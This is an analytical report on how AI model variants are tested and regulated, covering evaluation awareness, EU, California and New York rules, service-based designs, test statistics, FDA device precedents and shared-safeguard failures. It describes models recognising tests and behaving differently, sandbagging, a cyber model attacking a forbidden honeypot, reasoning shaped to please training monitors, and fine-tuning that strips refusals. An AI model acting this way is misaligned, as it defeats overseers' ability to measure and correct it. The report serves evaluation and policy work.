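| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Both tests are needed to tell the models apart. GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o was far more likely to help. On the second test, o1 scored close to Gemini, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would have yielded much more information. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute for testing one. They want government institutes to have that access so that someone other than the developer can check the figures.

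Product pages can blur the distinction further. Anthropic's benchmark table lists a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, in the Fable 5.2 column, but a small label attributes it to Mythos 5.2. A Fable customer who asked for such work would probably get an answer from Opus 4.8. The 67.6% in the Opus 5.5 column was measured without safeguards, and ordinary customers don't get that version either. The same row lists 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so readers can't use that figure to rank OpenAI's model against Anthropic's.

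Outsiders often can't repeat such tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on internal testing systems or on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. The analysis adds that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more about its model comparisons than OpenAI and Google do in the system cards Simula reviewed.

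### OpenAI's assessment of its cyber models

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber separately from its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before launching it in August 2026. The launch announcement gave sample answers from each version as well as the completion rates. In one example, a user asked for a tool to bypass the password store on Apple computers and decrypt a browser's cookies. Sol refused both with and without its safeguards, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

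The announcement gives less detail about the model's dangers. It omits the scores behind OpenAI's judgement that the model was "High" but not "Critical". OpenAI also postponed the system card, so customers could start using the model before they could read the full evaluation. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and OpenAI has published separate cards for other variants, including GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

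The announcement also did not give a rate of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI published the model's honeypot results in November, alongside those for GPT-6 Cyber, but a security team would have wanted them in August, before connecting the model to a client's network.

### When a model notices the test

Testing the right version is of limited use if the model behaves differently during tests. Many behavioural tests put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could blackmail someone, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

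Anthropic and two outside groups found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed signs of this awareness about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model linked to fake or suspicious content, it voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. Anthropic thought the model was probably not trying to fool anyone. Recognising a test may have brought its ethical principles to mind.

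The signs have since become more common. In the 5.2 generation, possible signs of suspicion appeared in up to 43% of automated behaviour checks, according to news.at, which attributes the figure to Anthropic's system card. The rate was probably lower in some of the checks, and a possible sign may not mean that the model had worked out it was being tested. The figure also may not measure the same thing as the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, so the two don't establish a threefold rise. Anthropic says the 5.2 models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

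Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.57 × 2%, or about 1.1%, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, one-twentieth of the true rate.

Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can also miss cases. Anthropic's researchers found that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, so a transcript in which it mentions no suspicion is weaker evidence that it believed the situation was real.

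An overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes how Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, tried to assess early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The models recognised the tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

Developers can make the tests more realistic, which was one purpose of *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to Anthropic's automated auditing tool. They can also rely less on staged tests. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's assessment of the 5.2 models also drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of real internal use, external testing and research into the models' internal workings. A model doing an engineer's real work is less likely to mistake it for a test, but rare failures may take months to appear.

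A model's awareness that it is being tested does less to undermine tests of the safeguards. A separate classifier that blocks requests for ransomware should work the same way in a test as in normal use, although developers still need test examples that resemble what attackers send. Tests of ability fall in between. A model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, but Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of this.

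### When the law requires a new assessment

The European Union, California and New York have rules on powerful general-purpose models. Unlike the rules for many medical devices, these do not require the government to approve each variant before release. Developers do the assessments, and the rules differ on when a changed model needs a new one. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's law and the EU's code of practice, among other regimes.

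#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 treat everything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that reading, Fable and Mythos are one model. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are also one model, provided OpenAI did the extra training itself.

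The developer may still have to reassess the model. Companies voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer sends regulators a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code gives the example of further training that materially changes what the model can do. Loosening the model's safeguards could also undermine the explanation if it relied on the stricter ones.

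A small model that a developer trains from scratch on a larger model's outputs is a new model, and it may fall below the compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 20 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. This count may understate what the small model can do, because it leaves out the larger model's training, from which the small model also benefits.

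If the small model does count as a systemic-risk model, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code normally expects, provided the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. A distilled model that is less capable but has weaker refusals could meet the benchmark condition and still fail on safeguards.

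The Commission's compute test applies when a different company modifies the model. As an indicative rule, that company takes on a provider's duties if its modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

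Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this figure. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/500,000 of it. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on 10 examples. A test based on computation may identify a company that has given a model substantial new abilities, but it will miss one that has used little computation to remove the model's refusals.

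#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators.

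The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the large companies to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A company could reasonably count only changes to the weights, which would exclude a pair like Fable and Mythos, or count any change that gives users access to dangerous abilities, which would include the pair. There is a stronger case for calling a model substantially modified after further training like OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, because that training removed most of the model's refusals of advanced security requests.

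Delaying a system card doesn't in itself break this rule, because the required information can appear in another document. Compliance would depend on whether what OpenAI published at launch contained enough of that information.

SB 53 is unlikely to cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, because the law applies only to developers that have themselves used a very large amount of computation. It usually won't cover a small distilled model either. The law counts the computation a developer uses to modify an earlier model, but it has no express rule that counts the teacher model's training towards a student model with fresh weights.

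#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it applies from January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law, so developers who change a model's safeguards or train it further face much the same question under both laws of whether the new version is substantially different.

The original bill went further on distillation. The version legislators passed in June 2025 expressly covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amendments reworked the text to follow California's pattern, so a developer with such a model should check the amended definitions rather than rely on summaries of the 2025 bill.

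| Change | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different safeguards, same weights | Same model; update the report if the change undermines it | New report if the developer's own criteria count the change as substantial | Much as in California |
| Further training by the developer | Same model; update the report if abilities or risks change materially | New report if substantial, which is likelier here | Much as in California |
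| Further training by another company | New provider if it uses over a third of the original computation | Outside the law unless the company itself uses over 10²⁶ operations | Probably much as in California |
| Small distilled model with fresh weights | New model; relief if similarly safe to an assessed one | Usually outside, below 10²⁶ operations | Express coverage in the 2025 bill; depends on the amended definitions |

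## Whether separate validation lowers risk

Rules about when a developer must reassess a variant are based on the assumption that reassessment makes people safer. Separate validation means gathering evidence that a variant is acceptable for its own use, instead of relying on tests of the general model it came from. Engineers have good reasons to favour separate validation, but most of those reasons depend on the variant being used only for what its developer tested.

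### The argument from bounded scope

A system with a narrow task has fewer inputs and actions to test. An assistant that can use any of 10 tools at each of five steps can carry out 10⁵, or 100,000, different sequences of actions. With only two tools, it can carry out 2⁵, or 32, so a tester could try them all. Restricting inputs also makes testing easier. A program that accepts only an order number and a postcode has few kinds of input to test, while nobody can exhaustively test one that accepts any text.

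Separation also limits how far a change spreads. If a shop retrains its delivery assistant, earlier test results for its returns assistant remain valid, provided the two share nothing that changed. If one model does both jobs, training it on deliveries could also alter how it handles returns, since further training can change behaviour well outside the subject being trained.

Safety engineers already assess physical products separately for each use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The same humanoid robot would need different safety cases for a care home and a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can push. In the factory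 the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they go near it.

Some car safety standards let engineers assess a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel or only one on the rear axle, and covering every layout was more complex than analysing an actual design. A general language model is much harder to assess this way, because customers decide what to connect it to after the developer has finished testing.

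### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied similar reasoning to the future of AI as a whole. He argued that developers could get the same range of abilities from a large collection of services, including services that build new services, as from a single agent pursuing goals across every field. Safety researchers had mostly imagined very advanced AI as such an agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system could be far better than any human translator and still be a service, because it stops once it has translated the document.

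Drexler expected this arrangement to make testing easier. Developers could test components individually and reuse those that had proved reliable, such as a vision system or a motion planner. They could examine a model that predicts human preferences without wondering whether a larger agent was using it to deceive them. Independent services could also criticise each other's proposals. A single system trained end to end on everything might have no part that a tester could isolate.

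Drexler wanted components to learn from many settings and then do focused work. A driving system that learns only from roads will have few examples of a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. In his scheme, a service is testable because its task is limited, so a model with broad knowledge could still be testable.

#### The objections

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. He doubted that the services would stay both safe and separate, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

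Part of Ngo's objection is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the reply. Many tasks also use the same mental abilities, so one system that has them all may be more efficient than dozens that each have to learn them.

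Ngo also objects that companies may remove the people who work between services. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company may connect the two directly and give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. A service that selects and combines other services for new tasks would also need broad knowledge and long-term plans, which would make it much like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

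In his report, Drexler concedes some of this, warning that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how strongly efficiency will push companies to merge services and remove human checks.

Connecting services also creates combinations that testing each one separately doesn't cover. A company with 20 services has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Suppose one service reads email, another fills in payment forms and a third makes the payments. Each might pass its own tests, yet a fraudulent email could lead to a payment if the third service treats any completed form as genuine. Finding this fault requires testing the whole chain.

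A later essay, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argues that Drexler's report overlooked foundation models, which developers train once at great expense and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In its hypothetical example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. With a foundation model, the shared training costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would then cost about $1.01 trillion instead of $10 trillion, so hardly anyone would build ten separate systems. The essay predicts that specialised AIs will be built from a few base models and inherit some of their problems. It adds that having so few developers could make the technology easier to control.

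The products of 2026 fit this account better than one in which services are built separately. OpenAI's specialised models for security and biology, for example, are versions of its general ones. Such products can still do bounded tasks, so Drexler's case for testing by task still applies. His hope that each component could be tested once and then reused is less realistic when a developer replaces the base model they share every few months.

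### What a clean test record proves

The benefit of splitting a model also depends on how much evidence each variant gets. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate p and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

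p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. A model with a higher true failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

If a general model passes 30,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If a developer splits the same tests evenly among five variants, one for each field, and each passes all 6,000 of its tests, the upper bound for each is 1 in 2,000. The bound is higher because each variant had fewer tests, and doesn't show that the variants are five times riskier. The general model's figure is an average across all five fields, and its bound in any one field depends on how many of the tests came from that field.

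| Arrangement of 30,000 clean tests | Upper bound in each field | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Five variants, 6,000 tests each | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| General model, 6,000 tests in each of five fields | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| General model, 29,000 tests in one field and 250 in each of the other four | 1 in 9,700 in the main field, 1 in 83 in the others | 1 in 420 |

The averages assume that customers use the five fields equally. The top two rows are identical, so splitting a model adds no statistical evidence by itself. The bottom row has the same number of tests, but if most of them were about programming, it could hide a failure rate of over 1% in medicine, for example. Separate validation makes this less likely because someone has to produce a result for the medical variant. A developer can get the same benefit by reporting a general model's results field by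 field.

Testing variants separately also makes it more likely that at least one bad variant passes. If all five variants fail once in 2,000 attempts on average, each has a 5% chance of completing 6,000 tests without a failure. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Reducing this to 5% would take about 9,200 tests per variant. The same correction applies to a general model with separate results for five fields.

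The rule also requires that no test fails. One failure in 6,000 tests raises the bound from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,260. A developer that fixes the fault needs new tests to restore the old bound, because it has now adjusted the model to pass the original ones.

The tests must also resemble real use. If 6,000 prompts are rewordings of 60 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 60 tests, for which the bound is 1 in 20. Attackers don't choose requests at random, so a model with a low average failure rate can still have a jailbreak that works every time. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase could pass any number of tests that don't contain the phrase. The 3/n rule is therefore more useful for ordinary errors in routine work than for deliberate misuse or misaligned behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

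### Enforcing the scope

A variant's narrow scope helps only if something enforces it. A developer might market a model for delivery questions and test it only on those, but if customers can ask it anything, the test results cover only part of what it does.

Withholding the means of doing harm is the most dependable limit, and it also avoids a lot of testing. Suppose a shop wants its assistant to issue an unauthorised refund no more than once in a million requests. To show this by testing alone, the shop would need about 3 million tests without an unauthorised refund. If the assistant can't access the refund system, the shop only needs to check the access controls, which are ordinary software that an engineer can inspect. The assistant could still tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't, so the shop would have to test for that error separately.

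Filtering requests is less dependable. Suppose 2% of requests to the delivery assistant concern something else, and a filter catches nine-tenths of them. The remaining 0.2% reach a model that nobody has tested on such requests and that might fail on all of them. With 6,000 clean tests on delivery questions, the upper bound for all requests is

0.98 × 1/2,000 + 0.002 ≈ 0.0025,

or 1 in 400. The filter's misses account for about four-fifths of that figure. Running another 6,000 delivery tests would barely improve it, while a filter that caught 99% of the other requests would reduce the bound to about 1 in 1,450. Without any filter it would be about 1 in 49. The money for validating a narrow model may therefore be better spent on the filter than on the model.

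This calculation assumes that the shop knows how often its filter fails. The shop would have to measure that too, on the sort of requests its customers send.

### Fewer tests after a change

Separation can also reduce repeated testing. Suppose a developer has five variants, updates each one four times a year, and runs 6,000 tests on a variant after each update. It would run 120,000 tests a year for the 20 updates. If it made the same 20 updates one at a time to a general model, and repeated all 30,000 tests after each, it would run 600,000.

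The saving disappears if the developer combines the general model's updates into four releases a year, because four full rounds also take 120,000 tests. Customers would then wait up to three months for an improvement. Separate variants are therefore most valuable when an urgent fix in one field can't wait for the next general release.

The calculation also assumes that each update affects only one variant. If the developer replaces the base model, all five variants need new tests, just as a general model would. A large change to the base could also make the old variants' results unreliable for deciding which tests matter.

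A variant can behave differently when the system around it changes, even if its weights stay the same. Abbas and colleagues point out that a deployed assistant may depend on a search index, stored memories, tools and a router, and that an update can change validated behaviour without anyone noticing. They want operators to assess the whole system and repeat the relevant tests across updates. For the shop, a new returns policy in the search index could matter more than a new version of the model. Separation saves work here only if the shop records which assistants use that index.

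### Evidence from AI models

A direct test of whether separate validation lowers risk would compare the harm caused by several separately validated variants with the harm caused by one general model. The evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their 2026 variants don't make this comparison, and Drexler and Ngo made arguments about systems that did not yet exist. A direct comparison may exist elsewhere, but without one the claim remains an inference.

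The evidence that variants differ is much better. Judging GPT-5.6-Cyber by GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals would have been badly misleading, so testing it separately clearly produced useful information.

Validation results reduce harm only when someone acts on them. GPT-6 Cyber comes closest to an example of this. OpenAI trained it to stay within its permitted scope, and it attacked the forbidden honeypot far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber had. But the base model had also changed, and OpenAI reported results from a test environment and did not count incidents among customers. OpenAI could also have run the same test on a general model and trained that model in response.

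Testing has its own risks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Each extra variant that a developer tests with reduced refusals is another chance for an accident, unless the test environment keeps that variant contained.

A fair comparison would use the same base model, tasks and testing budget. One group of customers would use a general model that the developer had tested across five fields, and a similar group would use five variants that the developer had validated separately. Researchers would count incidents in both groups, including any that arose when a request went to the wrong variant.

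If the general model caused one incident per 100,000 requests and separation halved that rate, such a study would need about 4.7 million requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would expect about 47 incidents with the general model and 24 with the separate variants. A large provider could collect that much data on ordinary errors, but no experiment of this kind would be practical or acceptable for a catastrophe that might happen once in many years.

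### Medical devices as a comparison

Medicine has a longer record of regulators assessing products for particular uses, and a recent example of one AI model behind several products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows companies to sell many medical devices through 510(k) clearance. Companies must show that their device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Clearance applies to a stated use, so a company with clearance for a device that flags one condition can't market it for diagnosing others.

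#### One model, many uses

The Israeli company Aidoc makes software that analyses medical scans. Its foundation model, CARE, first reached the market in a tool for spotting rib fractures, which Aidoc built as a new version of an existing product. Shryock (2025) reports in *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection* that foundation models can cut the development time of such applications from years to weeks.

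In January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a much broader CARE product for triage of abdominal CT scans. The software flags scans that may show an urgent problem so that a radiologist can read them sooner. Aidoc (2026) says the clearance added 11 conditions to three that the FDA had already cleared. The agency considered the new conditions together in a single submission. According to Aidoc, its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review, made this possible.

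The company still measured performance on each condition. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), an unofficial copy of the FDA's data on the device, gives the results for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The software flagged 98.6% of affected scans (sensitivity) and left 98.5% of unaffected scans unflagged (specificity). It had to exceed 80% on both measures. Innolitics says the study used existing scans from six US sites.

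The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 95.1% to 99.8%, which is consistent with the software missing 2 of about 144 affected scans. Even if it had missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 2%. This is reasonable evidence for a triage tool, but far too little to establish a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 or lower, which a developer might want for a dangerous action.

Results for individual conditions also don't show how often the whole product raises a false alarm. Aidoc reports a mean specificity of 98% across the 11 conditions. If false alarms for different conditions were independent, the chance of at least one on a scan with none of the conditions would be 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. The real figure may be lower, because a single confusing scan may cause several false alarms. Hospitals need the combined rate because it determines how often radiologists interrupt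 their work for a false alarm.

Aidoc claims that its product produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools. This is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison between one general model and several narrow ones, and it favours the general model. But Aidoc is describing its own product, and the claim is about false alerts, not harm to patients. The tools may also differ in age, training data and the scans used to test them, so the claim doesn't show how much of the difference comes from combining the conditions.

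In February, the FDA cleared another CARE product for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder. Aidoc is no longer the only company taking this approach. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared DeepHealth's foundation-model product, which finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

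These cases show that a regulator can require evidence for each use without requiring a separate model for each. They don't yet show that requiring this evidence prevents harm, because the products are new and the clearance studies measured accuracy on past scans.

#### The same model in a riskier job

Aidoc's next product, First Read, drafts radiology reports from chest X-rays. In its June 2026 announcement, Aidoc says First Read extends the same "clinically validated foundation" to report drafting. The FDA has given it a breakthrough designation, which is not a clearance.

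The earlier validation is only partly relevant to this use. When the triage software misses a case, the scan normally stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, though the delay can be serious. A mistake in a draft report could enter the patient's record if a busy radiologist trusts the text, a danger that Aidoc acknowledges. The triage study tested whether the software flagged scans correctly, so it provides little evidence about whether a drafted sentence is accurate, complete or misleading.

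This case is similar to that of the robot in the care home and the factory. Because the model is shared, developers may have good reason to expect that First Read will recognise abnormalities, but they need new evidence about what happens when it writes about them.

#### Changes agreed in advance

Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers avoid some repeated FDA reviews by submitting a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

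For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new brand of scanner. It could commit to releasing the update only if sensitivity on a fixed set of scans stays above 95% overall and does not fall below 90% for any patient group. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to draft reports, would need its own review.

An unofficial record of Aidoc's January clearance, *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), lists no authorised plan, and neither does the *BriefCase-Triage* record for February. Aidoc must therefore consider whether each significant change to these devices needs a new clearance.

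A shared model makes such plans harder to write. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures $150M to accelerate clinical-grade CARE* reports that Aidoc intends to move all its models to CARE. An update to CARE could then affect every product at once. The diverticulitis figures suggest a test set of about 280 scans. Retesting the 15 conditions from the two 2026 clearances with that many scans each would take about 4,200 scans, unless the same scans could be used for several conditions. After an update to a separate diverticulitis model, only that model would need retesting, on about 280 scans. Aidoc could instead freeze an old copy of CARE for each product, which would keep the test results valid but delay improvements and leave more versions to maintain.

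#### What recalls reveal

The 510(k) process also provides evidence about what happens when regulators rely on a product's resemblance to an older one. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves this class for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

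Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as those cleared on the basis of matched predicates without a Class I recall. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 3.59 to 11.40, but even its lower end is a large difference.

The newer devices may have inherited a design fault. They may also belong to a type of product that is hard to make safely, such as ventilators, in which case both generations would have recalls even without a shared fault. Matching reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The study therefore shows that a recalled predicate is a strong warning sign, but not how many recalls a different choice of predicate would have prevented.

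The Hill reports that the FDA disputed the findings. The agency said it acts against devices that rely on a recalled predicate when the manufacturer has not dealt with the root cause, and that it can deny clearance. A recalled predicate can still be useful if the manufacturer has understood and corrected the fault.

A companion study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because years of use had exposed the older products' faults. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that recalls were also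 more common among devices that cited several predicates. Combining features from different products may create problems that none of them had alone, as might happen with the email and payment services.

Reviewing a device more thoroughly before sale doesn't eliminate serious recalls. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, describes a study of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade. More than a third later had serious recalls, and the researchers found no major, consistent features that would have identified them beforehand. This rate isn't comparable with the 510(k) results, because high-risk devices are inherently more dangerous. The findings do suggest that validation before release, even for a defined use, needs to be followed by monitoring.

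### What carries over to general AI models

Aidoc's clearances are a useful example for AI products with a fixed job. The developer of a customer-service assistant could list its permitted tasks, set a minimum score for each and test each one separately, even if one model performs them all. The developer could also limit the model to a role where mistakes have limited consequences, like that of triage software when a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

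The comparison is much weaker for a general assistant. Aidoc's software receives a CT scan and returns an alert about a known list of conditions. Experts can usually agree on whether the condition was present, and patients don't try to fool the software. A general model accepts almost any text, may have tools that its developer never tested, and attracts people who look for ways around its safeguards. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which wouldn't be expected of software that reads scans.

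The recall studies are relevant to AI mainly as a warning about relying on evidence from an earlier product. The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is similarly safe to one already assessed, which resembles the use of a predicate. An assessor should therefore check whether the earlier model has had serious incidents since its assessment, whether the developer found their cause, and whether that cause is still present in the new model. An assessor couldn't answer any of these questions from a good benchmark score recorded when the earlier model was released.

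AI developers also have less chance to learn from older products. A medical device may be in use for years before another company cites it as a predicate, but an AI developer may build several variants on the same base before a rare fault appears.

Developers of hosted models have one advantage over most device makers, because they can withdraw an unsafe model from every customer at once, without finding and replacing equipment in thousands of hospitals. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

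## When shared components fail together

If a developer builds five variants on one set of weights, a fault in those weights is in all five, so a customer can't avoid it by switching between them. Faults in other shared components can affect fewer models or more. A classifier's blind spot affects only the variants behind that classifier, while a false claim repeated across the internet can affect models from rival companies.

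| Shared component | A possible fault | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A tendency to use passwords the model was never given | Every variant with those weights, such as Fable and Mythos |
| Base model | A flaw learned in pretraining | Every variant built on it, unless further training removes the flaw |
| Training data | A false claim that appears on many websites | Most models trained on public text, including competitors' |
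| Reward model | A preference for confident answers, right or wrong | Every model trained on its scores |
| Classifier | A kind of harmful request it doesn't recognise | Every variant that relies on it |
| Servers | An outage or a break-in | Every variant running on them |
| Access system | An impostor who passes the vetting | Every variant that the approval unlocks |

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that scores answers during training so that people don't have to judge each one. Its preferences end up in the weights of every model it helps to train. A developer could therefore pretrain two models separately and still give both the same bad habit by using one reward model to train them.

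Theft is the clearest example of a risk shared by variants with the same weights. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think such attackers were making this a priority. Because Fable has the same weights, a thief could take them from any server that runs Fable, without the classifiers.

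Faults in the training process can recur in models with different weights. Anthropic reports that technical errors let the training signal depend on the chain of thought in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes, as had happened with some earlier models. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Variants can also share the tests meant to find their faults. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In 2026 the company discovered that the result depended partly on which processor each run used, and that this had affected every past run. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, the speed-up for Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to 51 times, and Sonnet 4.6 went from well below Opus 4.6 to above it. The results still showed rapid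 improvement overall, and Anthropic had already stopped relying on this test for its risk thresholds. But a similar bug in a more important test could have led the company to misjudge a whole product range at once.

### Two safeguards with a common weakness

Suppose a harmful request has to get past two safeguards, the model's trained refusals and a separate classifier, and each fails on 1% of such requests. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000 of these requests (0.01 × 0.01).

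Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common causes. Let p be the probability that each safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that have a common cause. A common-cause failure defeats both safeguards, and this happens with probability βp. The other failures, with probability (1 − β)p for each safeguard, are independent. Adding the two routes gives

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

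If the probability of failure is p = 0.01 and a common cause accounts for a tenth of failures (β = 0.1), the probability of a joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about 11 times the probability if failures were independent (0.0001).

The table extends the calculation to a third safeguard, on the assumption that the common cause defeats all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
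|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At β = 0.1, the third safeguard adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Common causes account for most joint failures once β exceeds roughly p, the probability that each safeguard fails. The more reliable the safeguards are, the smaller the β needed for this to happen. If each fails once in 10,000 times, a β of 0.001 is enough.

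McDermid and colleagues ask whether this part of safety engineering could help people judge the strength of AI guardrails. They distinguish common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables several machines, from common-mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. They also suggest a way to interpret Google DeepMind's aim of keeping incidents below a set number when a model has dangerous abilities. If an "incident" means that one protection was triggered, several more would still have to fail before anyone came to harm, but this reasoning holds only to the extent that the protections are independent.

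A developer can estimate the dependence between two safeguards by recording whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose testers collect 200 harmful requests that got past the classifier and find that the model also fails to refuse 30 of them. The model fails on 15% of these requests, but on only 1% of harmful requests overall. If p = 0.01 for both safeguards, β is about 0.14.

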